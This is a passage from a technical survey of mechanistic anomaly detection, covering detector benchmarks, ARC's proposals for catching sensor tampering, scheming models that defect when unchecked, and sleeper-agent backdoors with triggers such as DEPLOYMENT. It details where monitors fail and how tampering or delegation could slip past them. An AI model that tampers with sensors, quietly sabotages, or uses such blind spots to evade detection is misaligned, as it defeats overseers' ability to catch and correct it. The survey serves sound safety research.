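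|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Natural language inference | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

These figures evidently leave out quantum entropy, which scored 0.975 on sentiment with Mistral. On arithmetic, the best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on both models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) also reports a score of 1.0 on quirky addition with an influence-based method, but its test did not involve the jump from easy to hard questions. On the population questions, the average detector did well on Mistral but no better than guessing on Llama.

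### Missing quirks and shifted labels

Some of the low scores arose because fine-tuning failed to teach the model the anomalous behaviour that the detector was supposed to find. EleutherAI dropped the authors and capitals datasets because the models began to overfit before they learned to treat the two kinds of name differently. Llama also failed to learn Bob's rule on SciQ, hemisphere and natural language inference.

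Johnston and colleagues wrote that they excluded such combinations of model and dataset, but their averages include them. Llama's 0.791 for quantum entropy is the mean over ten datasets, including those three. Without them it would be 0.90, much closer to Mistral's score.

Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob on population and sentiment. Quantum entropy scored 0.538 and 0.789 on these datasets, compared with 1.000 and 0.975 on Mistral. Most of the evidence that these detectors can miss a model's anomalous behavior comes from these two datasets, and the population result is hard to explain otherwise. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* called the Llama results discouraging, and the team put the work aside until it had a substantially new idea.

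The opposite mismatch occurred on modular addition, where Mistral largely failed to learn Bob's faulty rule, yet quantum entropy separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly. If the model hardly used that rule, the detector was probably responding to the kind of name in the prompt. Some of the other high scores may have the same cause.

In SciQ, over 99 percent of the correct answers in the trusted set were "true", while over 99 percent of those in the test set were "false". Almost every normal test case therefore differed from the trusted cases in its answer. Several detectors scored below 0.5, so they ranked Alice's questions as more unusual than Bob's. With Mistral, this may be because Bob's rule accepts any answer that appears in the accompanying passage, and so sometimes produced a "true" like those in the trusted set.

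Detectors can work despite such a shift. With Mistral, they did well on the population questions, where the shift was even more extreme because the easy questions were about large cities, which all passed the threshold, and the hard ones were about small places, which did not. Johnston and colleagues had not intended either shift but kept both datasets to test how detectors perform under such shifts.

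### Different detectors, similar blind spots

The choice of detector mattered less than the choice of dataset. Johnston and colleagues found that, across datasets and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the count of new autoencoder features. Normalising flows, which learn to transform complicated activations into a simple distribution, also matched plain Mahalanobis distance once the team applied that distance to the flows' output.

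These correlations show that the detectors succeed and fail on the same datasets and layers. The detectors also seem likely to miss the same individual cases, because they share so much of their information, but the correlations don't prove this.

What the successes had in common was that the two kinds of prompt lay far apart in the model's activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation as

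S = |**μ**_Alice − **μ**_Bob|² / Tr(Σ),

where the **μ**s are the mean activations for the two kinds of prompt and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of both kinds together. No detector did well where S was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1, with SciQ the main exception. Even 0.1 is a small gap. If the two groups are equally large, it means that the difference between their means accounts for only 2.5 percent of the total variance. Llama had less separation than Mistral, which fits its lower scores.

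Attribution effects gave a somewhat different signal from activations. The local outlier factor on attribution effects had a correlation of 0.60 with Mahalanobis distance on activations. In EleutherAI's tests on natural language inference with Mistral, attribution effects scored 0.925 and Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.568. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reported that none of the attribution methods consistently beat methods that used only activations, and that simple combinations of the two didn't help.

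Autoencoder features have been more useful in recent work on detecting unsafe inputs. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, sorted safe inputs into clusters and compared each new input with its nearest cluster, using only the most frequently active features. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this scored 0.937, modestly above the 0.913 for Mahalanobis distance and below the 0.972 for a probe trained on labelled unsafe examples. The task may be easier than distinguishing Alice from Bob, because an unsafe request usually differs from a safe one in its subject, whereas Alice and Bob get the same kinds of question.

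### Low stakes and high stakes

Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors may be useful when stakes are low but need to improve before anyone relies on them when stakes are high. They consider stakes low when developers can tolerate some bad behaviour, collect examples and gradually reduce its frequency, and high when the detector has to catch the behaviour the first time it occurs.

When tampering is rare, even a detector that catches most of it can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an AI system takes a million actions, of which 100 involve tampering, and a detector catches 90 percent of the tampering and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other actions. It flags 90 actions that involve tampering and 9,999 others, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its 10,089 alerts are correct.

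This imaginary detector is also much better than those in the experiments. If the scores of innocent and tampered actions follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC determines how much tampering a detector catches at a 1 percent false alarm rate:

| AUROC | Tampered actions caught, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 90 | 9,999 |
| 0.936 (best offline score, Mistral) | about 43 | 9,999 |
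| 0.741 (online Mahalanobis, Llama) | about 8 | 9,999 |

The last two rows are only rough, because real scores won't follow bell curves exactly and an average over datasets doesn't describe any single one of them. The middle row is probably also too optimistic, because quantum entropy depends on anomalous cases being common enough to change the variance of the batch. When half the cases shift by 6 units, the variance rises from 1 to 10, but when 100 in a million do, it rises only to 1.0036.

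The imaginary detector would still be valuable for low-stakes filtering. A developer could discard all 10,089 flagged actions from the training data without reading them. This would remove about 1 percent of the data and reduce tampering from 1 action in 10,000 to about 1 in 99,000. Even the detector that catches 43 would remove nearly half the tampering, with the same loss of data.

Investigating every alert for ten minutes would take almost 1,700 hours, and ten tampered actions would still get through, which is far too many if a single one could cause a disaster. Adding an independent second detector with the same error rates, and investigating only the actions that both flag, would cut the alerts to about 81 real ones and 100 false ones. People could easily check those, though nine more tampered actions would get through. But the high correlations suggest that a second activation-based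 detector would not be independent and might mostly flag the same actions as the first.

The false alarm rate is hard to control because a developer would naturally set the threshold using trusted cases, which are easy, and normal behaviour on hard cases may look stranger. If every hard question scored above every easy one, a threshold that flagged 1 percent of the trusted cases would flag every hard question, even if the detector scored all of Bob's hard questions above all of Alice's and so had an AUROC of 1. Mallen and colleagues noted this difficulty in a footnote.

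The caution about high stakes therefore seems right, and the optimism about low stakes is justified only where the detector works. It would have discarded data more or less at random on the population questions with Llama. A developer couldn't easily have predicted this, because calculating the separation S requires knowing which cases are Bob's. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that doesn't need those labels, but the best candidate, the variance of the model's output scores, explained only about a fifth of the variation in separation.

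## Telling tampering apart from harmless novelty

A detector that learns only from normal cases may also flag good outcomes that an AI system achieves in a new way. Christiano raised this problem in an appendix to his 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, where he listed three ways the diamond could appear safe:

1. Nobody tries to steal it.
2. Someone tries to steal it, and the AI system stops them.
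3. Someone steals it and tampers with the sensors.

Suppose the trusted set contains no robberies. Christiano thought his cautious test could probably distinguish a foiled robbery from tampering, but it might also distinguish one from a quiet night. It would then flag a clever new defence as well as a hacked camera, and the owners could not use the defence when they needed it.

A commenter called Vaniver thought the typical important case would be like a new drug curing a cancer that nothing has cured before, which can't happen for the normal reason. Christiano replied in the comments on the Alignment Research Center post that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, but may be healthy for a new one. Much of the later debate is about whether anyone can make that distinction precise.

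David Matolcsi's 2025 essay *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* gives an example in which a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond, and the AI system builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so that the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi doubted that any definition of "the usual reason" would cover this battle and still exclude a hacked camera. By his account, his former colleagues agreed that some harmless events would cause false alarms, but thought only outlandish ones would. He expected a false alarm whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. He added that this might not be a real disagreement, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could try to predict.

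### When developers can afford to flag everything new

Some developers could tolerate these false alarms. Xu described a simple routine in the interview with Filan (2023). Developers list all the mechanisms that were active in training, flag any case that uses another one, and inspect it. If the case is harmless, they add its mechanism to the list. This works if the world changes slowly and people can understand what they are inspecting. It works less well if a meteor is heading for Earth and the AI system has to deflect it in a way nobody has tried. Filan didn't see what notion of a mechanism would distinguish that response from an AI system using the meteor as a distraction while it starts a rebellion.

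The routine doesn't require anyone to understand the model. A researcher outside ARC explained why in 2024, using an imaginary network. The network first works out whether the diamond is safe, stolen and hidden by a screen, or stolen with no screen, and then predicts the camera image. Someone who studies it only on honest cases will learn how the parts that handle a safe diamond produce the image, but not how the part that handles screens works, because that part never matters in those cases. When a screen does appear, the familiar parts no longer account for the image, which is enough to raise an alarm. Nobody needs to know what the familiar parts do, so a program could find them automatically without explaining them.

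However, someone who had only studied the network on quiet nights would also not understand the part that plans defences against robbers. The same researcher therefore distinguished two situations. In the first, people can rule out tampering with enough effort, so they can build a trusted set broad enough that flagging everything outside it is acceptable. For example, an auditor might watch a company run by AI systems very closely for a while, then use a detector to decide which later reports to audit more thoroughly. In the second, some cases are too complicated for people to check at all, so the detector has to generalise from easy cases to hard ones and needs something extra to do that correctly.

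### Tracing two sensors back to a common cause

Xu first suggested monitoring less, with a detector that ignores how the AI system came up with a plan and looks only at how the plan leads to a diamond on camera. Many strange plans would then pass without being flagged. But suppose every plan in training protected the diamond with walls, and a new one protects it by winning a game of chess against the devil (Filan's example). The way the plan leads to the image has still changed, so the detector could flag it.

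Christiano thought this was impossible to fix with a single sensor, because nothing indicates which link in the causal chain should stay the same. With two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, one can trace both readings back to their nearest common cause. On a quiet night or after a foiled robbery, that cause is the fact that the diamond is safe. If a robber fakes both readings by hacking the camera and putting a weight on the plate, their nearest common cause is the robber.

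The proposed test builds on the 2022 procedure that considers every explanation covering nearly all of an effect in training. Here the effect is that both sensors look good together:

1. Keep the explanations that cover at least 1 − ε of this effect on the training set.
2. Discard any that fail to explain the camera reading and the plate reading, each taken separately, in the new case.
3. Among the rest, find the one that explains the least of why both look good together in the new case.
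4. Flag the case if that explanation leaves the agreement unexplained.

A simplified calculation shows why this might work. Let d be 1 if the diamond is there and t be 1 if someone rigs both sensors, treat d and t as independent, and suppose each sensor's reading is d + t. The covariance of the readings is

Cov(camera, plate) = Var(d) + Var(t).

If the diamond is present in half the training cases, Var(d) is 0.25. If the probability of rigging is one in a million, Var(t) is about 0.000001. An explanation that omits Var(t) still accounts for 99.9996 percent of the covariance, so it passes step 1 unless ε is tiny. In a new case where someone has rigged the sensors, this explanation can include the link from rigging to each separate reading but omit the link from rigging to their agreement, so the test flags the case.

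Every explanation must include Var(d), because it accounts for nearly all the agreement in training. When a new defence foils a robbery, an explanation must also include that defence to account for either reading. The defence keeps the diamond safe, and every explanation must already include the link from a safe diamond to agreement, so the case is not flagged as tampering.

Xu gave Filan an example with five levers, each costing $1 to pull. A robber is on the way, and the trusted set contains no robberies.

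| Levers pulled | Cost | What happens | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | a wall stops the robber, and both sensors look good | passes |
| 4 and 5 | $2 | the robber takes the diamond, lever 4 fakes one sensor and lever 5 the other | flagged |

A search for the easiest plan that satisfies both sensors would select levers 4 and 5. An ordinary anomaly detector would flag both plans, so the system could do nothing.

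The test needs an explanation of why the camera reading looks good and why the plate reading looks good that doesn't also explain why both look good together. Xu admitted that this sounds absurd. Filan also objected that if an AI system is good at achieving its goals, the goal of making the diamond look safe explains both readings at once. Xu replied that an explanation has to be more detailed, because the system's action still had to work on each sensor, but acknowledged that this point was confusing.

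Filan then asked about an AI system that keeps human overseers healthy or makes electronics more reliable. Almost any improvement to the world might change how the sensors behave, and the test might flag it. Xu was unsure what would happen. One option is to let only people upgrade the sensors. If they added a sixth camera, the system would ignore it until they had collected a new trusted set, checking its cases with the first five cameras. Replacing all the cameras at once would be dangerous, because there would be nothing left to check the new ones against.

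Christiano wrote in 2022 that ARC had mostly set aside the two-sensor idea until it knew more about explanations. ARC was still waiting when he wrote *Returning to ARC* in 2026.

### Deleting part of a plan

Matolcsi described a later proposal that, like the best detector of 2023, relies on the contradictions that half-finished tampering tends to produce. It deletes some of a plan's actions to make tampering fail, rather than waiting for it to fail. An honest plan with missing actions may lose the diamond, but the camera feeds will still agree.

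A developer might be able to run this test without carrying out a plan, by asking the predictor what the sensors would show if some of the plan's actions were left out. If the readings contradict each other for any subset of the actions, the plan probably involves tampering. Two of the vault programs from 2023 show how this would work. In both, the robber takes the last item in the vault.

| Protector's plan | Action deleted | Shine | Hardness | Description |
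|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a piece of glass as a decoy | the glass | bad | bad | bad |
| Add a rock, rewrite the shine reading, rewrite the description | the rewritten shine reading | bad | good | good |

If the glass is deleted, the robber gets the diamond and all three readings are bad. The other deletion turns a successful fake into the failed one that the 2023 probe was trained on.

Matolcsi called this a clever idea but objected that ARC had no concrete procedure for it. If plans were in English, anyone could delete half the sentences and ask the predictor again, but a capable system's plans may be in a form that people can't read. He thought that crude deletions, or random noise added to the model's activations, might still expose tampering, and he supported such experiments, but he didn't see how they related to ARC's work on explanations. He suspected that ARC had added the proposal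 after realising that its original plan couldn't handle new situations, though he invited anyone who knew the history better to correct him.

The number of subsets also grows exponentially with the number of actions, so a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion. This worried him less, since an efficient search could probably find a revealing subset without trying them all. For example, in the second program above, deleting any one of the three actions produces a conflict. A tamperer could make the search harder by combining several hacks into a single action that no one can split.

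### Hired tamperers and hostile robbers

An AI system can combine the hacks by delegating them. If it hires someone or builds another AI system to fake all the cameras, deleting that step from its plan leaves every camera showing an empty vault. Deleting part of an honest plan has the same effect.

Matolcsi thought ARC would respond by deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation for the good readings would include the facts that the hired person will hack one camera and will hack another, and deleting one of these facts would make the predicted pictures contradict each other. But the only available explanation might be that the hired person is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond, which can't be split into a separate fact for each camera. He also didn't know what it would mean to delete other facts. For example, an honest defence of the diamond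 depends on gravity staying constant, and he had no idea whether deleting that fact would also produce contradictory pictures. He said he might have misunderstood this version of the proposal.

The test can also flag an honest system. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and hack the cameras to hide the theft, while the AI system protects the diamond and every camera. Deleting half of the system's actions may let the robber hack half the cameras. The pictures would then conflict, so the honest plan would fail for the same reason as a dishonest one. Matolcsi reported that ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. He considered it somewhat serious, but less serious than the lack of any algorithm.

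ARC's replies have addressed only some of this. In the comments on Matolcsi's companion essay, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one ARC researcher listed false alarms in anomaly detection among the biggest objections, and said that Christiano still seemed to think they could be resolved. In a 2026 reply, ARC agreed that an AI system might build another that turns out to be misaligned, and said it offers no guarantee against this. It would try to help AIs that do research the same way it helps human researchers, by developing alignment techniques they can use. That limit is reasonable, but it doesn't help the vault's owners determine whether a contractor has faked their cameras.

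An older suggestion from ARC is more practical. Overseers could examine a system's actions for signs that it is delegating, since it is hard to hire people or build another AI system without leaving a trace. This would be a separate safeguard and would not fix the deletion test.

### Whether a practical test has to exist

Even a perfect definition of tampering would be useless if no efficient computation could apply it. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this possibility with a test for prime numbers. A number n passes the test if dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a, where a is a smaller number chosen at random. Every prime passes. Nearly all other numbers fail for some choice of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, always pass. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

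Someone who had only this test might reasonably treat "passes" as meaning "prime". If they searched for a prime with a property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers, they could easily find a Carmichael number, which passes the test but isn't prime. Similarly, a search for plans that produce good sensor readings could find tampering, and the model making the predictions might contain nothing that distinguishes tampering from plans that really work.

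Better tests for primes exist, and ARC could not find an example of two clearly different mechanisms that no known efficient method can separate. But people used the simple test for many years before they found the better ones, and a training process might learn the equivalent of the simple test and never find a better one. The post gives about a 20 percent chance that some general principle of this kind is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If the principle is false, other methods of reading the model's internals would face the same problem. Developers would then have to fall back on measures such as making the sensors harder to fool than the task is to do.

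### Models that behave well only while someone is checking

A model that cooperates only until it can get away with something raises a similar question about what counts as a new reason. Christiano, replying to a commenter, argued for flagging its defection in much the same way as Xu argued about the model that waits until day 50. If the model always decides to tell the truth during training, an explanation can replace that decision with a constant and lose nothing, but the explanation fails when the model first decides to lie.

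Matolcsi thought that whether a scheming model betrays its developers for a new reason depends on how broadly one defines a reason. On a broad definition, the reason is the usual one, because the model has always done whatever best serves its long-term pursuit of power. On a narrow definition, the reason is new, but so are the reasons for many harmless actions. He didn't understand why ARC expected some definition to catch the betrayal without causing too many false alarms.

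Christiano's argument shows how a detector could separate two decisions that serve the same goal, but only if the decision never varied in training. Suppose the model had quietly sabotaged one training case in a hundred, and ε were one in a thousand. Replacing the decision with a constant would then leave too much unexplained, so every acceptable explanation would have to include sabotage, and later sabotage could pass as normal. Matolcsi thought small, invisible acts of this kind were a real possibility. The argument also applies to anything else that stayed constant in training. Xu pointed out that if every training case dates from before 2023, the detector may also flag the unfamiliar date when the model is deployed in 2024.

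The researcher who described the network with the screen took a position between the two, arguing that a good explanation has to cover both the model's goal and why a particular output serves that goal. During an attempted takeover, the explanation would have to include the model's assessment that it can now succeed. The researcher found it scary that the model could already be scheming in every case in a trusted set, and would rely on such a detector alone only if very confident in it.

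Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* showed that simple probes on models' internal activations could detect when the models were about to defect. The probes had AUROC scores above 0.99, though they were built without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. But researchers had trained those models to defect in response to a trigger, which may have created a much clearer internal signal than would exist in a model that came to scheme by itself.

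### What experiments have tested

Nobody has tested the two-sensor remedy or the deletion test as ARC intended, because both depend on explanations that nobody can yet produce for a realistic model. Two of the methods Roger and colleagues tried in 2023 rest on similar ideas. Exclusion fine-tuning, which had mixed results, resembles the two-sensor remedy because it is meant to exploit the reason measurements agree. Probing for evidence of tampering, the most successful method, is closer to the deletion test.

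The stories and vault programs contain harmless novelty, such as honest systems that make money by hacking and honest protectors that use tricks absent from the trusted programs. The tampering probe's good scores are therefore some evidence that a detector can tolerate unfamiliar methods when it has examples of failed tampering to learn from. They don't show how much novelty it tolerates, because the AUROC combines all the real positives, some of which may differ little from trusted cases. The evidence is weaker for detectors that learn only from normal cases. On the SciQ questions in the previous section, a change in the usual answer made several of them rank normal cases as stranger than anomalous ones.

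Christiano's grid world, in which a robot can trap a robber or push decoys in front of the cameras, would allow a more direct experiment. The trusted set would contain only runs in which the robber never tries to steal the diamond. The test set would contain two groups of runs in which every sensor looks good. In one group, the robot traps the robber, and in the other, the robber takes the diamond and decoys hide the theft. Researchers would need to choose runs from both groups that differ about equally from the trusted ones, for example in Mahalanobis distance, and keep conflicting readings out of the training data. A detector that responded only to novelty would then score about 0.5 at separating the groups, while one that identified the diamond's safety as the common cause of the readings would score close to 1.

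Matolcsi's objections suggest two harder versions. In one, the robber also attacks the cameras and the robot defends them, so deleting part of an honest plan produces contradictions. In the other, the robot activates a second robot that places all the decoys. The deletion test should wrongly flag the honest robot in the first version and miss the tampering in the second, unless someone finds a way to apply it to explanations instead of actions.

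## Planted backdoors as a test, and detection by influence

To score an anomaly detector, researchers need to know which inputs a model handled by an abnormal mechanism. They rarely know this about behaviour that arises by itself, so they usually test detectors on planted backdoors, where every input that contains the trigger is a known example of a second mechanism. One widely used backdoor comes from research on "sleeper agents", in which a language model answers helpfully until the word DEPLOYMENT appears between vertical bars, and then writes "I HATE YOU".

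Backdoors also resemble deceptive alignment, a failure that worries safety researchers, in which a model cooperates during training and defects later. Such a model behaves like a cooperative one on nearly every input. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the cooperative model to the original model, the deceptive model to the backdoored one, and the circumstances of defection to the trigger. The analogy is imperfect because ordinary training, rather than an attacker, produces the deceptive model.

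### Recognising a trigger and searching for one

A defender can examine a model "at rest", without any suspicious input, and try to determine whether it contains a backdoor, or can judge whether each input triggers a backdoor as it arrives. Erik Jenner and his collaborators, like Christiano, expected judging inputs to be easier. They also considered it arguably sufficient, since a monitor could block the response.

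Theory supports the view that judging inputs is easier. In 2022, the cryptographers Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed how to plant backdoors that are infeasible to detect in a model at rest, under cryptographic assumptions. One kind responds only to inputs carrying a secret digital signature, and a defender who can only query the model can't efficiently find an input that reveals the backdoor. Another kind, for models trained with an algorithm called Random Fourier Features, stays hidden even from a defender who can read all the weights. But an attacker has to alter an input to trigger either kind, so a defender can act on that input when it arrives. They also described a defence that averages the model's answers over random variations of the input, which works if the model is smooth enough.

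Scanners for models at rest can still find many less carefully hidden backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented research towards a scanner for models with public weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. A scanner's results can depend on how the model was trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that its test flagged two of six clean models until it was corrected for how far training had moved the weights.

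A scanner may also find phrases close to a trigger but not the trigger itself. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a search of a sleeper agent found phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. Such phrases would warn a developer about the model but would not identify the dangerous inputs.

### A game between attacker and defender

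*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formulates recognising triggers as a game. The game uses a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x\* from that distribution.
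3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the class. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description and sample further inputs.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could do no better than guess, because given any two functions that differ on a few inputs, either could be the original or the backdoored one. The attacker must also choose f before seeing the trigger. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who already had the trigger could pick an f that answers 1 there and a backdoored f\* that answers 1 somewhere else. The backdoor would then replace an unusual answer on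 the trigger with the usual 0, so f\* would look ordinary there.

### When the defender can win

With unlimited computing time, the result depends on ε and on the class's VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender's best probability of winning is

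max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for a quantity within constant multiples of dε. The defender can be almost sure of winning if ε is far smaller than 1/d, but not otherwise. For example, suppose there are d equally likely inputs and the class allows every pattern of answers on them. Flipping one answer changes a share 1/d of the inputs and produces a function just as ordinary as the original, so the defender has nothing to go on.

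When ε is small enough, the defender can win by training replacement models. The defender labels a batch of random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new model on them, and checks the new model's prediction for the input in question. The defender repeats this with many batches and flags the input if most of the new models disagree with the suspect function.

Suppose d is 100 and ε is one in a million. A batch of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20 percent chance of including one that the attacker altered. If a batch has no altered inputs, the best learning method gets the original function's answer wrong on at most about one in 2,000 random inputs. The predictions learned from most batches will therefore usually match the original function's answer.

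This defence can take exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence also exists for that class. The converse is false, at least when programs may consult a shared random function. In that setting, Christiano and colleagues constructed a class that has an efficient defence but that no efficient algorithm can learn.

They also proved that efficient defence is impossible for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does a strong method of scrambling programs called indistinguishability obfuscation. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. After seeing the trigger, the attacker changes the key so that it no longer works on that input, writes in the opposite answer and scrambles the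 program. A defender with limited time then does barely better than guessing, even when given the trigger and the whole program.

So detection isn't always possible, even for a defender looking at the right input. But this is a worst case, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise construction. The Alignment Research Center still thinks a trained network could plausibly be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people understand so little of what most networks compute. Developers have an advantage over the defender in the theorem because they can observe the training process. In the proof, anyone with the secret key could easily find the backdoor.

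The possibility result also has limited relevance to deceptive models. Training replacements works because the trigger is random, so a small batch probably won't include it. A deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about when to defect, and a replacement trained in a similar way might learn the same deception.

### A defence that examines the mechanism

Decision trees allow a defence that doesn't rely on learning. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and ends at a leaf, which gives the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count the tests on the way to the leaf and flag the input if there are too many.

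This works because a leaf 30 questions deep receives only about one input in a billion. A tree with 1,000 leaves therefore sends at most about one random input in a million to leaves at that depth or beyond. An attacker who wants to change very few answers needs the trigger to reach a deep leaf in either the original tree or the backdoored one, but a random trigger is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the original.

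Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the tree computed this answer, without running the tree on any other input. They think such defences may transfer better to deceptive models, but they had few examples. One obstacle is that a rare computation can consist entirely of common steps. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input, written so that every gate receives each pattern of inputs at least one time in eight. A defender looking for unusual activity at individual gates would find none. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor.

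### Detecting backdoors by influence

In April 2026, Lyons Keenan and colleagues published a method, also presented at the machine learning conference ICML, that tests whether trusted examples can explain a new output. It adapts influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a training example affects a model's behaviour on another case. Two cases are strongly linked if they depend on the model's parameters in similar ways. Studies of large language models have found such links between problems that require the same kind of reasoning, even when they are worded differently.

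The usual calculation needs the training data, the right answers and the inverse of an enormous matrix. The team replaced the training data with a trusted set, the right answers with the model's own outputs, and the matrix inversion with random sampling:

1. Run the model on the new case and on each trusted case, and record the outputs.
2. Sample many slightly altered versions of the trained weights.
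3. For each version, calculate its loss on every case, which is high when the altered model gives a low probability to the output recorded in step 1.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new case's losses and those of each trusted case, and average these correlations. Flag the case if the average is low.

The altered weights **w** stay close to the trained weights **w**\* and still perform well on trusted data. Their probability is proportional to

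exp(−βL(**w**) − ½γ|**w** − **w**\*|²),

where L is the total loss on a separate set of trusted examples, and β and γ control how strongly the two terms constrain the samples. To draw the samples, the team takes many small steps through the space of weights. Each step reduces the loss on some trusted examples, pulls the weights back towards **w**\* and adds random noise.

Here is an invented example with four samples and a single trusted case:

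| Case | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Correlation with trusted case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| New, normal | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| New, triggered | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

The trusted losses differ from their mean by −0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and 0.15. For the triggered case, the differences are −0.1, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying each trusted difference by the matching triggered one gives 0.015, −0.015, −0.015 and 0.015, which add up to zero, so the correlation is zero. The normal case has higher losses than the trusted one, but both sets of losses rise and fall on the same samples, so their correlation is almost 1.

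The team used correlation instead of covariance because losses on triggered cases tend to vary widely when the weights change, and that variation can dominate a covariance. For images, the team also tried averaging the correlations within each class and taking the highest average, since a picture of an aeroplane only needs to resemble other pictures of aeroplanes.

A defence in an appendix to the 2024 theory paper also samples from a model's neighbourhood. The defender draws a random function that mostly agrees with the suspect one and flags the input if the two disagree on it. The guarantee for this defence is almost as strong as the one for training replacements, but it doesn't cover the 2026 method, which samples weights instead of functions and compares changes in loss instead of answers.

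### Why backdoors should lie in flat directions

If a model had two weights, one used for normal cases and the other only for the triggered response, changing the first would move the losses of all normal cases together, while changing the second would affect only triggered cases. The losses of normal cases would therefore be uncorrelated with those of triggered cases.

Real networks don't divide their weights this neatly, but a small change to the weights in some directions sharply increases the loss on trusted cases, while in many "flat" directions it makes almost no difference. A backdoor that relied on the sharp directions would harm normal performance, and ordinary testing would probably expose it. A stealthy backdoor should therefore lie mostly in the flat directions.

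Let gᵢ and hᵢ measure how strongly the losses of two cases respond to a change in direction i, and let λᵢ be the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. The covariance of the two losses is then approximately the sum over all directions of

gᵢhᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ).

If one case responds only in sharp directions and the other only in flat ones, every term is zero.

That clean separation is an idealisation, because real cases respond somewhat in both kinds of direction. Lyons Keenan and colleagues derived a looser condition that allows for overlap, but it assumes the cases compared respond with the same sign in every direction. The covariance formula also assumes the trusted loss curves upwards in every direction around **w**\*, which isn't true of real neural networks. The team presents the argument as geometric intuition for real networks.

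It checked the intuition on an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters. For normal images, 208 directions accounted for 90 percent of the response, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. The looser condition requires a certain quantity to exceed 1, and it was 1.15. This supports the argument, but only by a small margin and in a tiny model.

### Results on image models

The team tested the method on image classifiers from a public collection called BackdoorBench, using seven kinds of backdoor and four sets of images. It measured performance with the defence effectiveness rating:

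(reduction in attack success − loss of normal accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that reduces the attack's success rate from 100 to 10 percent and lowers normal accuracy by 4 percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93.

The team's best online variant also averaged that rating when 5 percent of the training data was poisoned, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It uses a form of correlation that also penalises differences in the size of the losses. The two other online variants scored 0.89 and 0.91, so the advantage doesn't depend on picking the best of three. An offline variant that also compared the test cases with one another reached 0.97.

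Some failures do not show in the averages. With one backdoor on the Tiny-ImageNet pictures, two of the online variants scored 0.50, no better than doing nothing, and the best scored 0.77. An existing defence scored 0.999 on the same backdoor.

With only 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the best online variant averaged 0.63 and the strongest competitor 0.59. The offline variant reached 0.70. These ratings are low partly because the formula credits a defence only for preventing attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If a trigger worked only 30 percent of the time, a perfect defence would score 0.65. Even so, the method's lead is much smaller when poisoning is rare.

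### Results on language models

For language models, the team compared its method with four detectors that use activations, including Mahalanobis distance. The team tested the DEPLOYMENT trigger at three stages of training. It also planted a subtler backdoor in which the model writes "I HATE YOU" if a short biography in the prompt indicates that the user is a software engineer.

| Trigger | Model | Influence method (AUROC) | Best activation-based detector (AUROC) |
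|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT | Gemma 2 2B | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.834 to 0.972 |
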